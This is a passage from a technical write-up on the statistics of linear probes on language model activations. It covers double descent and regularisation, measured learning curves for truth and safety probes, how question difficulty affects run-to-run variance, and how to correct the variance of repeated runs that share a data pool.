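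The test error can therefore rise to a peak near n = d before it falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and the interpolation threshold is the point where the model can only just fit its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes the peak largely to variance, so runs with different training draws also disagree most there.

For normally distributed data with the same variance in every direction, standard formulas give the size of the peak. Write σ² for the variance of the noise in the labels and β for the true weights. The expected test error without a penalty, over and above the unavoidable σ², is

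σ²d / (n − d − 1) if n > d + 1

‖β‖²(1 − n/d) + σ²n / (d − n − 1) if n < d − 1

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, plotted the test error for d = 500, σ = 0.5 and ‖β‖ = 1. The formulas give these values for their setting:

| Training examples | Excess error without a penalty | Excess error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
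| 450 | 2.4 | 0.43 |
| 510 | 13.9 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.083 | 0.075 |

*The last column uses an approximation for large matrices.*

Without a penalty, doubling the training set from 250 to about 500 examples raises the excess error to a peak far above 1, which is the excess error of a model that ignores its input and always predicts zero. With the best penalty, the error has no peak.

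The peak doesn't depend on the data being normally distributed. *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (2020) proves a lower bound on the excess error that holds regardless of the data's distribution. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same pattern for regression on random features of the input. As examples are added, the error peaks when their number equals the number of features, then settles at a level that more data cannot improve.

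### How a penalty or fewer dimensions removes the peak

With a penalty λ, the noise in the labels contributes the following amount to the expected error in the setting of Nakkiran and colleagues:

σ² × sum over directions of γ² / (γ² + λ)²

Each γ is a singular value of the training data, which measures how far the examples spread out along one direction. If λ is zero, each term is 1/γ². Near the interpolation threshold, some γ are almost zero, so their terms are very large. If λ is positive, no term can exceed 1/(4λ). The best λ in the example is 125, which limits the noise contribution to 0.25 for any number of examples.

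*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) gives a similar explanation for neural networks, where the penalty again prevents a near-zero number in a denominator from making the error very large. It also explains why noisier labels raise the peak, so mislabelled questions could especially harm a weakly penalised probe.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, with the best penalty, an additional training example never raises the expected error when the data vary equally in all directions. The same is true of any stronger penalty, so a penalty that is too strong is safer than one that is too weak. The proof doesn't cover real activations, whose variance is very uneven. For normally distributed data with uneven variance, they conjecture that the result still holds and support this with numerical checks. They also construct a counterexample in which the data are not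 normal and the noise depends on the input. In experiments with classifiers on random features and with convolutional networks, a tuned penalty prevented the peak.

The survey in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) reports that the penalty generally lowers the peak without moving it, but also cites work in which the peak shifts. A penalty is not always necessary. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) cites earlier work in which the best penalty was sometimes close to zero.

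These theorems concern regression. In logistic regression without a penalty, the problem probably occurs where the data stop being separable, because a finite best solution first exists there and its weights are still very large. A strong L2 penalty avoids this by keeping the weights so small that every predicted probability is close to 0.5. With equally many true and false examples, the best weights are then proportional to the difference between the class means. A strongly penalised logistic regression is therefore almost a difference-of-means probe, whose expected error falls steadily as 1/n, without a peak.

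When measuring a learning curve, it helps to check how the software defines the penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues add a penalty with weight λ to the sum of the errors over all training examples, and in their setting the best λ is the same for every n. If the loss is an average, the equivalent λ shrinks as 1/n, so a fixed λ will be too strong for large training sets. One solution is to tune the penalty separately at each size. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tuned the penalty of its logistic probes on a development set, which is reserved for such choices.

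Reducing the number of dimensions before fitting the probe also reduces the spread. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 128 lowers the interpolation threshold of linear regression from 4,096 examples to 128, so a training set of 1,000 is far above it.

PCA can discard part of the signal because it ignores the labels. In the difference-of-means example, 100 examples per class gave 79% accuracy in 4,096 dimensions. In 128 dimensions, the same number would give 97% if PCA kept the whole gap between the classes, and 89% if it kept half of the squared gap. But in the second case accuracy could never exceed 92%, however many examples were available, so a reduction that improves accuracy with 100 examples can lower it with 10,000.

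### Measured learning curves

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how probes on language models improve with more data. They trained probes on 20 base models (models without chat training) using ten training-set sizes, from 32 to one million labelled examples. At each size they ran three seeds, each with a different draw of training examples, and they tested all probes for a task on the same 36,000 examples.

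They built six datasets for this purpose because public ones were too easy or too small. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that only counted words reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 1.00. On half of them, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached at least 0.90 with 32 examples. A learning curve that flattens that early may only show that the vocabulary is enough to predict the label. The new datasets consist of pairs of texts that differ only in the words that determine the label.

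Their larger probe, CC++, reads all layers at every token. The table shows how many labelled examples it needed to recognise false statements and to recognise harmful requests.

| Target AUROC | Harmful requests, 7B model | False statements, 7B model | False statements, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 96 | 6,200 | 480 |
| 0.85 | 330 | 16,000 | 790 |
| 0.90 | 920 | not reached | 2,900 |
| 0.95 | 19,000 | not reached | not reached |

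*Labelled examples that the CC++ probe needed on Qwen2.5 models, from the measurements of Wu and Wei. "Not reached" means not reached with one million.*

Returns do not flatten at any single number of examples. For the 7B model, raising the AUROC on harmful requests from 0.80 to 0.90 took about 800 more examples, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 took about 18,000. On false statements, the same model never reached 0.90. That task is hard partly because the test statements express relations, such as who is married to whom, that do not appear in the training set.

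The other probe that Wu and Wei tested is much closer to the usual truth probe. It is a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of one layer, with an L2 penalty that they chose separately for each seed. Its error, 1 − AUROC, approximately follows

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) / (1 + (N/H)^0.61)

on Qwen2.5 models, where N is the number of labelled examples, the floor is the error with unlimited data, and H is the half-way point, at which the error has fallen half of the way from 0.5 to the floor. For false statements and the 7B model, H is 99 examples. The formula then implies that about a fifth of the distance is left at 1,000 examples, a tenth at 3,600 and a hundredth at 185,000. The fit misses the measured errors by 0.025 on average and by up to 0.092, so these are rough figures.

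The half-way point depends heavily on the language model. At 8 billion parameters, Wu and Wei's fits for CC++ give a half-way point of about 140 examples for Qwen3.5 and about 1,200 for Qwen2.5 on the same task. Chat training also lowers it. For last-token probes on Qwen2.5, the constant that sets the half-way point was 281 for the base models and 16 for the chat versions. Many truth-probing experiments use chat models, so they may need fewer examples than the base-model curves suggest.

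The difference-of-means formula incorrectly predicts the effect of model size if D and s are assumed to stay the same. Activations have 896 dimensions in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 8,192 in the largest, so under that assumption the largest model would need about nine times as many examples. The half-way point of the last-token probe instead fell from 1,788 examples in the smallest model to 15 in the largest. The figure of 15 is an extrapolation, since the smallest training set had 32 examples.

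Larger models separate the classes better, but this can explain only part of the discrepancy. The last-token probes reached AUROCs of about 0.74 on the smallest model and 0.94 on the largest, which would correspond to gaps of 0.9s and 2.2s. With these gaps, the formula still predicts that a probe on the largest model needs about 1.5 times as many examples as one on the smallest. Probably only a small share of the dimensions matters for the probe, and that share shrinks as models get wider. If so, d is better understood as an effective number of dimensions, which the experimenter doesn't know in advance.

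Within one language model, the probe with more weights needs more data. On the 7B model, CC++ has 100,352 weights and a half-way point of 2,132 examples, while the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and a half-way point of 99 examples. With 32 examples, the last-token probe had a higher AUROC than CC++ on every Qwen2.5 model, by up to 0.28. CC++ overtook it at 10,000 examples on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. A comparison at a single training size can therefore favour either probe.

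Wu and Wei report that the error falls towards its floor as they add examples, with no double descent, as one would expect from the theory when the penalty is tuned. But each training size is about three times the previous one, so the curves could miss a narrow peak.

They report much less about the spread. The curves show averages over three seeds, and the uncertainty appears mostly as intervals for the fitted constants. For CC++ on harmful requests, the median standard deviation across seeds was 0.0003 in AUROC. That is tiny, but half of the training sizes behind this median were 10,000 or more, so it is weak evidence about probes trained on 100 examples. For false statements, the interval for the constant that sets the half-way point extends about 12% either side of the estimate, compared with 1% for harmful requests, so the seeds must have differed more on false statements. Neither the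 median nor these intervals show how quickly the spread shrinks with more examples. All seeds also share one test set, so the spread doesn't include variation from the choice of test examples.

Jia and Mu (2026) ran a smaller check in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a study of chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. They inserted an error into a step of this reasoning, let Gemma-2-9B-IT continue, and trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. They used PCA to reduce the probes' input from 10,752 activation values, taken from three positions, to 128 dimensions.

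Jia and Mu repeated the analysis with 5,000 examples instead of 2,000, and all results stayed within 3 points. Probes with one hidden layer reached an accuracy of 74.3% on the three-way prediction, compared with a best of 75.3% with 2,000 examples. They reached 80.1% on whether the model ignored the error (about 80% with 2,000) and 87.5% on whether it followed the error (86.2% with 2,000).

With five-fold cross-validation, these probes trained on about 1,600 and 4,000 examples, or 12 and 31 for each of the 128 dimensions. Both are well past the interpolation threshold of linear regression, so a flat curve is unsurprising. A probe that reads all 10,752 numbers may need more than 2,000 examples.

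Jia and Mu give no spread for this comparison. If the examples were independent, the binomial formula would give a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for the difference between two accuracies of 75%, one measured on 2,000 examples and the other on 5,000. The true value is probably higher because several examples come from the same question. The results are therefore consistent with either no gain or a gain of a point or two. The smaller sample was also unbalanced, because the order of the data file put 67% of its examples in the "ignored" class. If the larger sample had a different class balance, the comparison would reflect that as well as the number of examples.

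## How does question difficulty change the variance?

The difficulty of both the training and test questions can affect the variance between runs. Difficulty can also affect it through the size of the test set, because hard questions are scarce. Hard test questions can raise the variance if the probe gets them wrong in only some runs, but not if it gets them wrong in every run.

### Variance from individual test questions

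Suppose every run uses the same m test questions but a new draw of training examples, and the probe answers question i correctly in a fraction p_i of runs. If answers are scored 1 or 0 as before, the score on question i has variance p_i(1 − p_i) across runs. This variance is 0.25 at p_i = 0.5, 0.09 at p_i = 0.9, and zero if the probe gets the question right in every run or wrong in every run.

p_i depends on the margin M, the average distance between the question's score and the threshold, counted as positive on the correct side. If the score varies between runs with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of τ, then p_i = Φ(M/τ). When M is zero, the probe is right in half of runs and the variance is 0.25. When M is τ, it is right in 84% of runs and the variance is 0.13. When M is 2τ, it is right in 98% of runs and the variance is 0.02. When M is −τ or −2τ, the variances are the same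 as for τ and 2τ, but the probe is right in only 16% or 2% of runs. More training examples reduce τ, which moves p_i towards 1 if M is positive and towards 0 if M is negative.

The average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the test set is the mean of p_i minus the mean of p_i². Write p for the average accuracy. The mean of the squares equals p² plus the variance of the p_i across questions, so

mean of p_i(1 − p_i) = p(1 − p) − Var(p_i)

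If a probe answers a question correctly with probability p across runs, the variance of its result on that question is p(1 − p). If errors on different questions are independent, the variance of the score on a test of m questions is the mean of p(1 − p) over the questions, divided by m. For a given average accuracy, this variance is largest when all questions are equally hard for the probe.

| 100 test questions | Average accuracy | Spread between runs |
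|---|---|---|
| All right in 75% of runs | 75% | 4.3 |
| 50 always right, 50 right in half of runs | 75% | 3.5 |
| 75 always right, 25 always wrong | 75% | 0 |
| 50 always right, 50 always wrong | 50% | 0 |

*Spread in percentage points, calculated for a fixed test set and independent errors.*

Difficulty raises the variance only to the extent that it moves p_i closer to 0.5. If the 50 coin-flip questions were so hard that the probe always got them wrong, average accuracy would fall from 75% to 50% and the spread would disappear. A mislabelled test question can also lower accuracy without adding variance, because a probe that reliably gives the true answer is marked wrong in every run.

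The binomial formula used earlier, p(1 − p)/m, applies when each run draws new test questions from a large pool. Some runs then get more easy questions than others, which adds Var(p_i)/m to the variance and exactly offsets the subtracted term. Keeping the test set fixed removes this part of the variance, which is largest when the questions differ widely in difficulty.

An experimenter can estimate p_i(1 − p_i) from the share of runs in which the probe was right, but with few runs the estimate is too low on average. Multiplying it by R/(R − 1), where R is the number of independent runs, corrects this bias. For five runs, the factor is 1.25.

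### Errors that occur together

All test questions in a run share one probe, so a poor training draw can cause errors on many of them at once. If c is the average covariance between the results on two different questions, the variance of the score is

(mean of p_i(1 − p_i)) / m + (1 − 1/m) × c

The first part shrinks as the test set grows, but the second does not. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, proved that the average covariance over all possible pairs of questions equals the variance of the true accuracy between runs. This variance comes from the training draw and the optimiser in the earlier division by source.

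Even a tiny covariance between questions matters because there are so many pairs of questions. In the example with 50 certain questions and 50 coin flips, the average variance per question is 0.125. If the average covariance is 0.0004, about 0.3% of that, the spread rises from 3.5 to 4.1 points. With the same covariance and mix of questions, the spread is 2.3 points for 1,000 questions and stays above 2.0 however many more are added.

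Different faults in a probe produce different covariances. A run with a very noisy weight vector does worse on both true and false statements, so the covariance is positive. A run whose threshold is too high labels too many statements "false", so it does better on false statements and worse on true ones. In a balanced test set, these effects largely cancel.

Jordan also showed how to separate the two parts when the questions and the training procedure stay the same across many runs. The experimenter calculates the variance of the total score, subtracts the sum of the per-question variances divided by m², and multiplies the difference by m/(m − 1). On average, the result equals the variance in true accuracy, but with only a few runs it is very noisy and can be negative.

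### Predicting the variance from the error rate

For a task with two possible answers, Jordan derived a formula that needs no repeated runs:

variance of the test score ≈ error rate / (2m)

The derivation assumes a form of calibration. Take all the questions that a share q of runs labels "true". Calibration means that a share q of these questions really are true. A true question in this group is wrong in a share 1 − q of runs, and a false one in a share q. The average error rate in the group is therefore

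q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The variance of the result on each question is q(1 − q), whichever label is correct, so it is half the average error rate. This holds for every q, so the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) over all questions is half the overall error rate. Dividing this mean by m gives the formula if errors on different questions are independent. Otherwise, the variance in true accuracy, multiplied by 1 − 1/m, must be added.

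With an error rate of 25% and 100 questions, the formula gives a spread of 3.5 points, the same as in the example with certain and coin-flip questions. That example is calibrated if half of the coin-flip questions are true. With an error rate of 10%, the formula gives a spread about 25% smaller than the binomial formula's.

Jordan tested the theory mainly on CIFAR-10, an image benchmark with ten classes and 10,000 test images. Dividing the classes into two groups in every possible way produced 511 two-answer tasks, and the predicted spreads closely matched the measured ones (R² = 0.996). The independence assumption also held well on the original ten-class task after 64 passes through the training data, where it predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points and the measured value over 60,000 runs was 0.149. After four passes, it predicted 0.22 points, but the measured value was 0.56.

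These networks all had the same training data and differed only in their seeds. Under the same conditions, by contrast, a logistic regression with an L2 penalty gives the same probe in every converged run. The probe therefore answers each question either correctly in every run or incorrectly in every run, and the variance is zero at any error rate. Jordan also reports a regularised linear model whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation below 0.01 points across runs. The formula does not apply here, because the calibration assumption would hold only if the probe made no errors.

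If each run uses a new draw of training examples, the results do differ between runs, but the formula still need not be exact. This is easy to check with the difference-of-means example from the previous section, which has 4,096 dimensions and a gap of D = 4s between the classes.

| Training examples per class | Average accuracy | Actual spread | Jordan's formula | Binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
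| 100 | 79% | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 97% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

*Spread in percentage points with 200 fixed test questions, calculated without the covariance between questions.*

With 100 examples per class, Jordan's formula underestimates the spread. Each run's direction has its own large error, so runs often disagree about questions that a majority vote would get right. A question that 80% of runs label "true" is almost certainly true, rather than 80% likely to be true. With 10,000 examples, the formula overestimates the spread, because most of the remaining errors are on questions that nearly all runs get wrong. Only about 68% of the questions that 80% of these runs label "true" are actually true.

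When each probe is trained on a new draw of examples, the formula is therefore at best a rough guide to the part of the spread that comes from individual questions. It is also likely to fail when the test questions come from another dataset. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was 0.034 points on ImageNet, a larger image benchmark, and 0.257 points for the same networks on a set of sketches. Cho and colleagues saw the same pattern in probes on two of their models.

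### Hard training questions

Hard questions may have a smaller gap between the average activations of true and false statements. If the gap in the difference-of-means example is D = 2s instead of 4s, the accuracy formula gives 59% with 100 training examples per class and 72% with 1,000, down from 79% and 95%. Even with unlimited data, accuracy cannot exceed 84%. Because the formula contains n multiplied by D², halving the gap means the probe needs four times as many examples to get equally close to its limit.

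With 100 training examples per class and 200 new test questions in each run, the spread is similar for hard and easy questions, at 3.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 examples, the spread for hard questions is twice that for easy ones, 3.2 points compared with 1.6, because the probe is now nearly always right about the easy ones.

Labelling errors have a similar effect to a smaller gap. If a fraction η of each class is mislabelled, the expected difference between the two training averages shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η, while the noise stays about the same. Reaching the same accuracy then takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, or 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10% and 2.8 times at 20%. With a gap of 2s and 1,000 examples per class, mislabelling 20% lowers accuracy from 72% to 65%.

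Training on easy questions may therefore give better accuracy on hard questions than training on the hard questions themselves. Suppose the easy questions have a gap of 4s and the hard ones a gap of 2s in the same direction. A probe trained on 100 easy examples per class classifies 66% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 59% for a probe trained on 100 hard examples per class. With 1,000 examples per class, these figures rise to 79% and 72%.

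Easy training data lose their advantage if the easy and hard questions have truth directions that are too different. With 1,000 examples per class, easy data are better only if the cosine similarity between the directions is above about 0.70. With 100 examples per class, a similarity of 0.53 is enough, because the noise in the training averages matters more than the difference in direction. With unlimited data, easy examples can at best match hard ones.

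### An experiment with easy and hard questions

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compares easy and hard training data for the open model Llama-2-70b. It uses six human measures of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. It also uses a model-based measure, minimum description length, which reflects how much probability several smaller models assign to the correct answer, averaged over training sets of increasing size. Not every dataset had annotations for every measure.

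The definitions of easy and hard questions differed by measure. On ARC, a collection of school science questions, questions from grades 3 to 5 were easy and those from grade 8 were hard. On MMLU-STEM-5, which covers science, mathematics and computing, high-school questions were easy and college questions were hard. For the length and model-based measures, questions with the lowest 30% of values were easy and those with the highest 30% were hard.

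Their probe scored each possible answer to a question from the activations at the answer's last token, and chose the answer with the highest score. Its input combined one middle layer and the last layer, 16,384 numbers in total. They trained it on 160 questions with an L2 penalty of 1, repeated this with five seeds that selected different training questions, and tested it on all the remaining questions.

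| Dataset | Guessing | Model without examples | Model with examples in the prompt | Probe | Spread from the test draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 25% | 85.9% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 0.5 |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | 25% | 48.3% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 1.3 |
| StrategyQA | 54% | 62.4% | 70.0% | 68.8% | 1.0 |

*Accuracies from Hase and colleagues, averaged over five seeds, for training and test questions of all difficulties. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and its guessing figure is for always giving the commoner answer. The last column applies the binomial formula to the probe's accuracy, in percentage points.*

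The larger spread on MMLU-STEM-5 comes from its lower accuracy and its smaller number of questions. The table of accuracies gives no standard deviations over the five seeds, so it can't show whether the probe itself was less stable on the harder dataset.

Hase and colleagues trained probes on 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 questions and tested them on hard questions. They assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one. For the same labelling cost, training on easy questions gave higher accuracy more often than not. For MMLU-STEM-5, they also mislabelled some of the training data, making errors twice as common in the hard questions as in the easy ones. Training on easy questions was better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

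These results agree with the calculations for the difference-of-means probe, but the assumptions in both comparisons favour easy data. The cost ratio of two comes from the numbers of questions in MMLU-STEM-5 (1,143 high-school and 603 college), not from measured labelling costs.

The small number of hard questions also limited the training sets. Training on 160 of the 603 college questions leaves 443 for testing, and the random draw of test questions can cause a spread of up to 2.4 points. Training on 320 would leave 283 and raise the maximum spread to 3.0 points. Training on high-school questions instead leaves all 603 college questions for testing, which lowers the maximum to 2.0 points.

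### Why the recovery ratios are so uncertain

The main result of Hase and colleagues concerns in-context learning, in which the model sees solved examples in its prompt and nobody trains a probe. They measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy examples provide:

recovery = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy without examples)

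A value of 1 means that easy training examples are as good as hard ones for answering hard questions. The estimates ranged from 0.72 to 1.00, but some of the 95% confidence intervals, which allow for variation in both the test questions and the training examples, were very wide.

| Dataset and measure | Hard test questions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 1,588 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1,588 | 0.98 ± 0.36 |
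| MMLU-STEM-5, high school or college | 603 | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 427 | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8k (mathematics), reasoning steps | 333 | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

*Results of Hase and colleagues for in-context learning.*

The interval for MMLU-STEM-5 is wide enough that easy examples could provide 40% of the benefit of hard ones or could be clearly better. The paper calls its recovery results statistically significant, but for MMLU-STEM-5 and StrategyQA it reports p = 0.079 for the difference from zero, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

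Small test sets are only part of the reason, as the two intervals for ARC show. Recovery is a ratio, so it is also unstable when its denominator, the benefit of hard training, is small. When recovery is close to 1, its standard error is approximately the standard error of the difference between easy and hard training, divided by that benefit. Suppose the difference has a standard error of 2 points. If hard training improves accuracy by 8 points, recovery has a standard error of 0.25. If it improves accuracy by only 2 points, the standard error is 1.0, even though the accuracies are equally precise.

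These intervals are therefore of little use for estimating how much probes vary between runs. The accuracy at each difficulty level, with its standard deviation over training draws, would be more useful than the ratio.

### Probes on "quirky" language models

Mallen and colleagues tested how well probes trained on easy questions work on hard ones. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". In an addition task, for example, the models treat a sum as correct in "Bob" prompts if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in "Alice" prompts, then tested them on the hardest quarter in "Bob" prompts.

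The best method, a logistic regression that reads the activations for both possible answers, reached an average AUROC of 0.79 against the correct labels. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 on these questions, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on equally hard questions. The method recovered 75% of the gap between these two scores, compared with 89% when the training and test questions covered all difficulties.

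The extra difficulty lowered recovery less for difference-of-means probes (from 76% to 69%) than for ordinary logistic regression (from 81% to 68%). Training on only the easiest quarter may also have left fewer examples in some datasets, so the difference in difficulty may not explain the whole decline.

The recovery ratio was also unstable here. On questions about who wrote a book, the upper and lower reference AUROCs both rounded to 0.64, and recovery ranged from −23.8 to 5.4 across probing methods. Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the AUROCs before calculating an overall ratio. The result is usable, but it combines different models and datasets, so it doesn't measure the spread between runs on hard questions.

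More recent work on training whole language models found weaker generalization between difficulty levels. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided the questions of six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty and found that performance fell significantly as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, whether training used the easier or the harder questions. Hase and colleagues had found a milder drop. On college questions, recovery with in-context learning was 74% with grade 8 examples and 57% with grade 3 examples.

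The studies may disagree partly because they measured difficulty differently. The 2025 study estimated difficulty from language models' answers, while Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures. Questions that are hard for people can include many that are easy for a model, which narrows the gap between easy and hard questions for the model. Neither comparison settles how far a probe can generalise, since a probe leaves the language model unchanged.

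### Human and model-based difficulty

The choice of difficulty measure affects which questions count as hard. Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations between their difficulty measures, although accuracy fell with difficulty on nearly all of them. One exception was answer length on MMLU-STEM-5. For geography questions, Mallen and colleagues used a city's population as the measure, assuming that models know less about small cities, but population did not predict how well their models answered. For language tasks, they used the average loss of Pythia models of several sizes.

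Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on the activations of 60 language models to predict the difficulty of problems. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings for competition mathematics problems, which were derived from human results. The best correlation was 0.58 for GSM8k problems, whose ratings were derived from the results of language models. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than model-derived difficulty, but the two sets contain different problems, and noisier ratings or a narrower range of difficulty in GSM8k could also lower the correlation.

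Accurately predicting how hard questions are for people does not identify the ones that add most to the run-to-run variance. A college-level question can score far from the probe's threshold if the language model can answer it, and a grade-school question can score right at the threshold. Human difficulty is useful before an experiment, when there are no probe scores. Afterwards, the share of runs in which the probe is right on a question directly measures how much the result on that question varies between runs.

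Published results by difficulty level are usually averages. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) trained a probe to predict the entropy of a model's answers, which is high when repeated attempts at a problem give many different answers. The predicted entropy rose with the difficulty level of MATH500 problems and was higher still for problems from harder competitions. This shows that the probe's output varies with difficulty, but not that its score is less stable between runs on hard problems. Wu and Wei's comparison of false statements with harmful requests comes closer to showing this, but it covers two different tasks rather than two levels of difficulty within one task.

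Model-based difficulty scores also vary between runs. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and calculated several difficulty scores for every training image. Most of these scores varied more between runs for harder images. The researchers then averaged the scores over five runs and split the images into an easy half and a hard half. With another five runs, 5 to 20% of the images changed halves, and the median image moved by 3 to 10% of the full ranking. The classifiers were neural networks trained from scratch, so these figures may not apply to probes.

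For probes, five runs also give only a rough estimate of p_i. A question that the probe gets right in 90% of runs will be right in all five runs 59% of the time, and will then appear to add no variance. Choosing the questions with the most errors in five runs creates a further bias, because some of them will have been chosen due to bad luck, and the probe will do better on those in the next five. An experimenter can avoid this bias by using one set of runs to sort the questions and another to measure accuracy and spread.

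## What do repeated runs reduce, and what do they leave?

Repeating a probing experiment makes the average score more precise, but only by reducing the error from whatever varies between runs. Anything the runs share, such as the pool or the test set, shifts every score in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove that shift.

### Independent runs

If R runs are independent and each score has variance v, the sum of the scores has variance Rv. The average is the sum divided by R, so

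variance of the average = Rv / R² = v / R

The standard error is the square root of this variance. More runs do not narrow the spread of single runs. Narrowing that spread requires a change in the experiment itself, such as more training examples or a larger test set.

More runs also improve the estimate of the spread. The five invented accuracies from the beginning had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If such scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 1.3 to 6.4 points. If the same standard deviation had come from 20 runs, the interval would be 1.7 to 3.3 points, and with three runs, as in several of the truth-probe papers above, it would be 1.2 to 14.

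### Runs that share a pool or a test set

Runs that draw on the same pool are not independent. If the pool happens to contain many easy questions, all the scores will be too high. Let r be the correlation between the scores of two such runs, which is the share of the variance that comes from what they have in common. The variance of the sum now also includes R(R − 1) covariances of rv each, so

variance of the average = [Rv + R(R − 1)rv] / R² = rv + (1 − r)v / R

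Only the part with R in the denominator shrinks as runs are added.

| Runs | Standard error if r = 0 | Standard error if r = 0.5 | What the usual formula gives if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

*Percentage points, for single runs with a spread of 4 points.*

With r = 0.5, even a million runs are only as informative as two independent ones. In general, the limit is 1/r independent runs.

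The last column shows the effect of overlooking the correlation. Correlated runs resemble each other, so their observed variance averages only (1 − r)v. With 100 runs, the error bar is about a tenth of what it should be.

When every run draws its training examples independently but uses the same m test questions, the variance that repeated runs leave depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. As the number of runs grows, the average score approaches the mean of p_i over these m questions, where p_i is again the fraction of runs in which the probe gets question i right. Another set of m questions would have a different mean, so the variance that remains after infinitely many runs is Var(p_i)/m.

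For a probe with 75% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error that remains after averaging many runs depends on how much its answers vary between runs. If it gets the same 150 questions right and the same 50 wrong every time, the standard error stays at 3.1 points, the full binomial spread. If it gets half the questions right in every run and each of the others right in half the runs, 1.8 points remain. If it gets every question right in 75% of runs, the standard error approaches zero.

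### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

An experimenter with a single pool cannot measure r directly, because that requires comparing runs on different pools. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proved that any general method for estimating the variance of the average from runs on a single pool must either be biased or sometimes give negative variances. They proposed a rough correction instead.

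In their setting, each of R runs randomly splits the pool into n₁ training and n₂ test questions. Write S² for the observed variance of the scores. Since S² is (1 − r)v on average, dividing the true variance of the average by it gives

[rv + (1 − r)v/R] / [(1 − r)v] = 1/R + r/(1 − r)

To choose r, they assume that the result on a test question depends on the question and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples are in it. The scores of two runs are then correlated only because their test sets overlap. On average, two random test sets share a fraction n₂/(n₁ + n₂) of their questions, and under this assumption that is also the correlation. The estimate becomes

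corrected variance of the average = (1/R + n₂/n₁) × S²

The 1,594 city sentences are split into 1,116 for training and 478 for testing, so n₂/n₁ is 0.43 and the assumed r is 0.30. If five runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the standard error would be 1.0 points by the usual formula and 1.8 points after the correction. With 100 runs and the same standard deviation, the standard errors would be 0.2 and 1.5 points.

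Nadeau and Bengio call their approximation "gross" but consider it better than assuming r = 0. They expect it to work when the classifier's decisions change little from one training set to another, for instance because the classifier is simple relative to the amount of data. A probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples may not meet this condition, in which case the corrected variance can be too large or too small.

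The conference version of *Inference for the Generalization Error* tested the correction on 500 sets of 300 examples drawn from a letter-recognition dataset. The tests were meant to reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected it far more often, while the corrected test did so at or slightly above that rate. Using more than 15 splits barely improved the ability to detect real differences.

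Their more cautious alternative is to split the pool into two halves with no questions in common and do all the runs separately in each. Half the squared difference between the two averages is an unbiased estimate of the variance for the smaller training sets that fit into half a pool, and probably an overestimate of the variance for the full pool. The experimenter repeats this with 5 to 10 random splits and averages the estimates, which takes little compute for probes on stored activations. *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets* (Corani and Benavoli, 2015) develops a Bayesian test that also accounts for the correlation from overlapping training sets.

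### Changing more than the seed

Correlation between runs limits what repetition can achieve, so it helps to make the runs differ in as many ways as possible. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared sources of variance on five deep-learning tasks (two with images, two with text and one with protein fragments), none of which involved probes. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance as redrawing the data.

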